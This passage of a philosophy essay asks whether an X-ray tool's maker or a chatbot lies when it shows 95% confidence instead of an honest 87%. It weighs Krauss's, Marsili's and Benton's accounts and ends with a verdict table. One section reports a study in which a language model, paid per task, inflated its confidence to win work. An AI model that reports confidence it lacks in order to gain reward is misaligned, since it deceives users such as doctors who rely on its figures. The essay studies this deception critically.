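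The altered number leaves the doctor's credence more accurate than it was, but less accurate than an honest number would have. Whether the maker lies therefore depends on which comparison Krauss intends. He defines the damage as the *increase* in inaccuracy the hearer suffers by trusting the speaker, and in his example he compares the hearer's new credence with her earlier one. Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, also uses the credence the hearer "previously held" as the baseline. By that comparison, the maker doesn't lie to this doctor if it asserts that the patient has pneumonia.

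But showing 95% might be a lie to her colleague. By the maker's estimate, believing that number would make someone's credence more accurate if it was below 0.79, but less accurate if it was between 0.79 and 0.95. The same number could be a lie to a doctor who had examined the patient and already strongly suspected pneumonia, but not to one who had no idea.

Comparing the altered number with an honest one would avoid this result, but the altered number could then leave the doctor better off. If Nizri and colleagues' formula describes what doctors believe, a doctor who sees the honest 87% ends up with a credence of about 0.75, and one who sees the altered 95% ends up at about 0.86. Her expected penalty is then about 0.127 with the honest number and about 0.113 with the altered one, so the maker would not harm her by either comparison.

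Krauss discusses a similar case of a well-meant falsehood. A speaker gives a claim a 60% chance of being true and knows her hearer gives it 90%. She says the claim is false, expecting this to lower the hearer's confidence to about 60%. Krauss doesn't count this as a lie, and says that if it seems like one, that is a drawback worth accepting.

All these calculations concern the doctor's credence in *pneumonia*. But Krauss counts only damage to the hearer's credence in the proposition the speaker asserts. If the maker asserts that the probability is 0.95, a doctor who trusts the display becomes more confident in a proposition the maker is almost certain is false. This damages her credence in that proposition, even if she started at 50% for pneumonia. So if the display gives a probability, the maker lies under Krauss's condition as well as Marsili's.

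### Objections to Krauss

Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, objects that some liars can't make their hearers worse off. Suppose a speaker asserts a claim she is certain is false to a hearer who is already certain it's true. She is surely lying, though his credence can't become any less accurate. If his credence had been 0.9, it could have risen slightly, and Krauss would count the same assertion as a lie. The X-ray display gives the same strange result if it is a guarded diagnosis. The maker would be lying to a doctor whose credence was already 0.94, but not to one whose credence was 0.95.

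Krauss's condition can also apply to someone who is trying to tell the truth. A radiologist who is 87% sure says "It's pneumonia" to a colleague who is also 87% sure, and expects him to become 95% sure. She expects his credence to become less accurate, so she meets the condition. Krauss doesn't say that everyone who meets it is lying, but Benton points out that Krauss would have to blame her as much as a liar who did the same damage.

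Marsili replies that a definition of lying should first of all fit the cases that people call lies. If it misses some of them, it can't explain what is wrong with lying in general. He thinks liars are to blame for breaking a norm of sincerity, and that they break it more seriously the surer they are that what they say is false. Most are also to blame for trying to deceive, and Krauss's idea of damage is useful here.

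This division applies to the maker's case. If the display gives a probability, the maker is almost certain that 95% is wrong, so showing it is very insincere. But the altered number does little damage, adding only 0.0064 to the doctor's expected penalty. The maker could reasonably argue that better treatment would outweigh this damage, but that wouldn't make the assertion sincere.

### When the chatbot inflates its own number

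A chatbot might write "I am 95% confident" when no one at the company chose that number. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) put a language model in a game where it earned a fee each time a user gave it a task, whether or not it succeeded. They told the model its true chance of success and let it report either high or low confidence. When that chance was low, it reported high confidence 56% of the time.

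The model's reports also fitted its incentives. When it expected one report to earn more than the other, it chose that one about 95% of the time. In a version with real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, the model was overconfident by an average of 9.6 percentage points outside the game and 19.2 points in it. When it gave a confidence of at least 90%, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time in it.

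The researchers had given the model the correct figure, so this looks more like insincerity than a mismatch between a model's words and its internal signals does. If the model believed that figure, it met Marsili's condition by reporting high confidence on a task it would probably fail. The report would be a lie only if the model was also capable of making assertions.

If a hospital's software changes a chatbot's "87%" to "95%", whoever programmed the change is like a clerk who alters a figure in a doctor's letter. The clerk deceives the reader, but it would be strange to say that he asserts "I am 95% confident" in his own name.

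### Verdicts on the two displays

In the table, the percentage is assumed to be part of the claim in the display or sentence. The maker prints 95% but believes the probability of pneumonia is 87%, and the chatbot writes "I am 95% confident" although its internal signals correspond to 87%.

| Account | Who asserts the X-ray score? | Is it a lie? | Who asserts the chatbot's sentence? | Is it a lie? |
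|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument reading | Nobody | No | Nobody | No |
| Williamson's knowledge norm | The maker, if the norm applies to it | Yes, if so | The chatbot, if the norm applies to it | Yes, if so and it believes the figure is wrong |
| Marsili's definition of assertion | The maker, if it presents the score as true and must answer for it | Yes, if so | Nobody, if the chatbot can't be accountable | No |
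| Butlin and Viebahn; Almotahari | Not the tool, but possibly the maker | Only if the maker asserts it | Nobody | No |
| Ludwig's proxy assertion | The maker or the hospital, if doctors take the score as its word | Yes for the maker; no for a hospital that believes the score | At most the company, speaking about its chatbot | Only if the company believes the figure is wrong |
| Williams and Bayne | Not the tool, but possibly the maker | Only if the maker asserts it | The chatbot, as a proto-assertor | Unclear |
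| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Possibly the maker, whose staff chose the words | Only if the maker asserts it | Nobody, because the sentence has no meaning | No |

None of these accounts gives much reason to call the X-ray tool itself a liar. If the altered score is a lie, the liar is the tool's maker. If the display were a guarded diagnosis instead, the maker would not be lying under any of these accounts, given Marsili's condition.

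Even if nobody asserts the altered number, the maker may still be deceiving doctors. People can deceive without asserting anything, as the shopkeeper does with his rigged scale, or someone who leaves the lights on so that burglars will think she is at home. The maker wants doctors to think pneumonia is more likely than its own data suggest. If it admitted this, it could lose their trust. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025), a study of displays that vehicles use to communicate with people nearby, reports that people who knew a display might deceive them trusted it less even when it didn't. If doctors discovered why the screen showed 95%, they would have good reason to distrust the next score, whether or not they thought the maker had lied.
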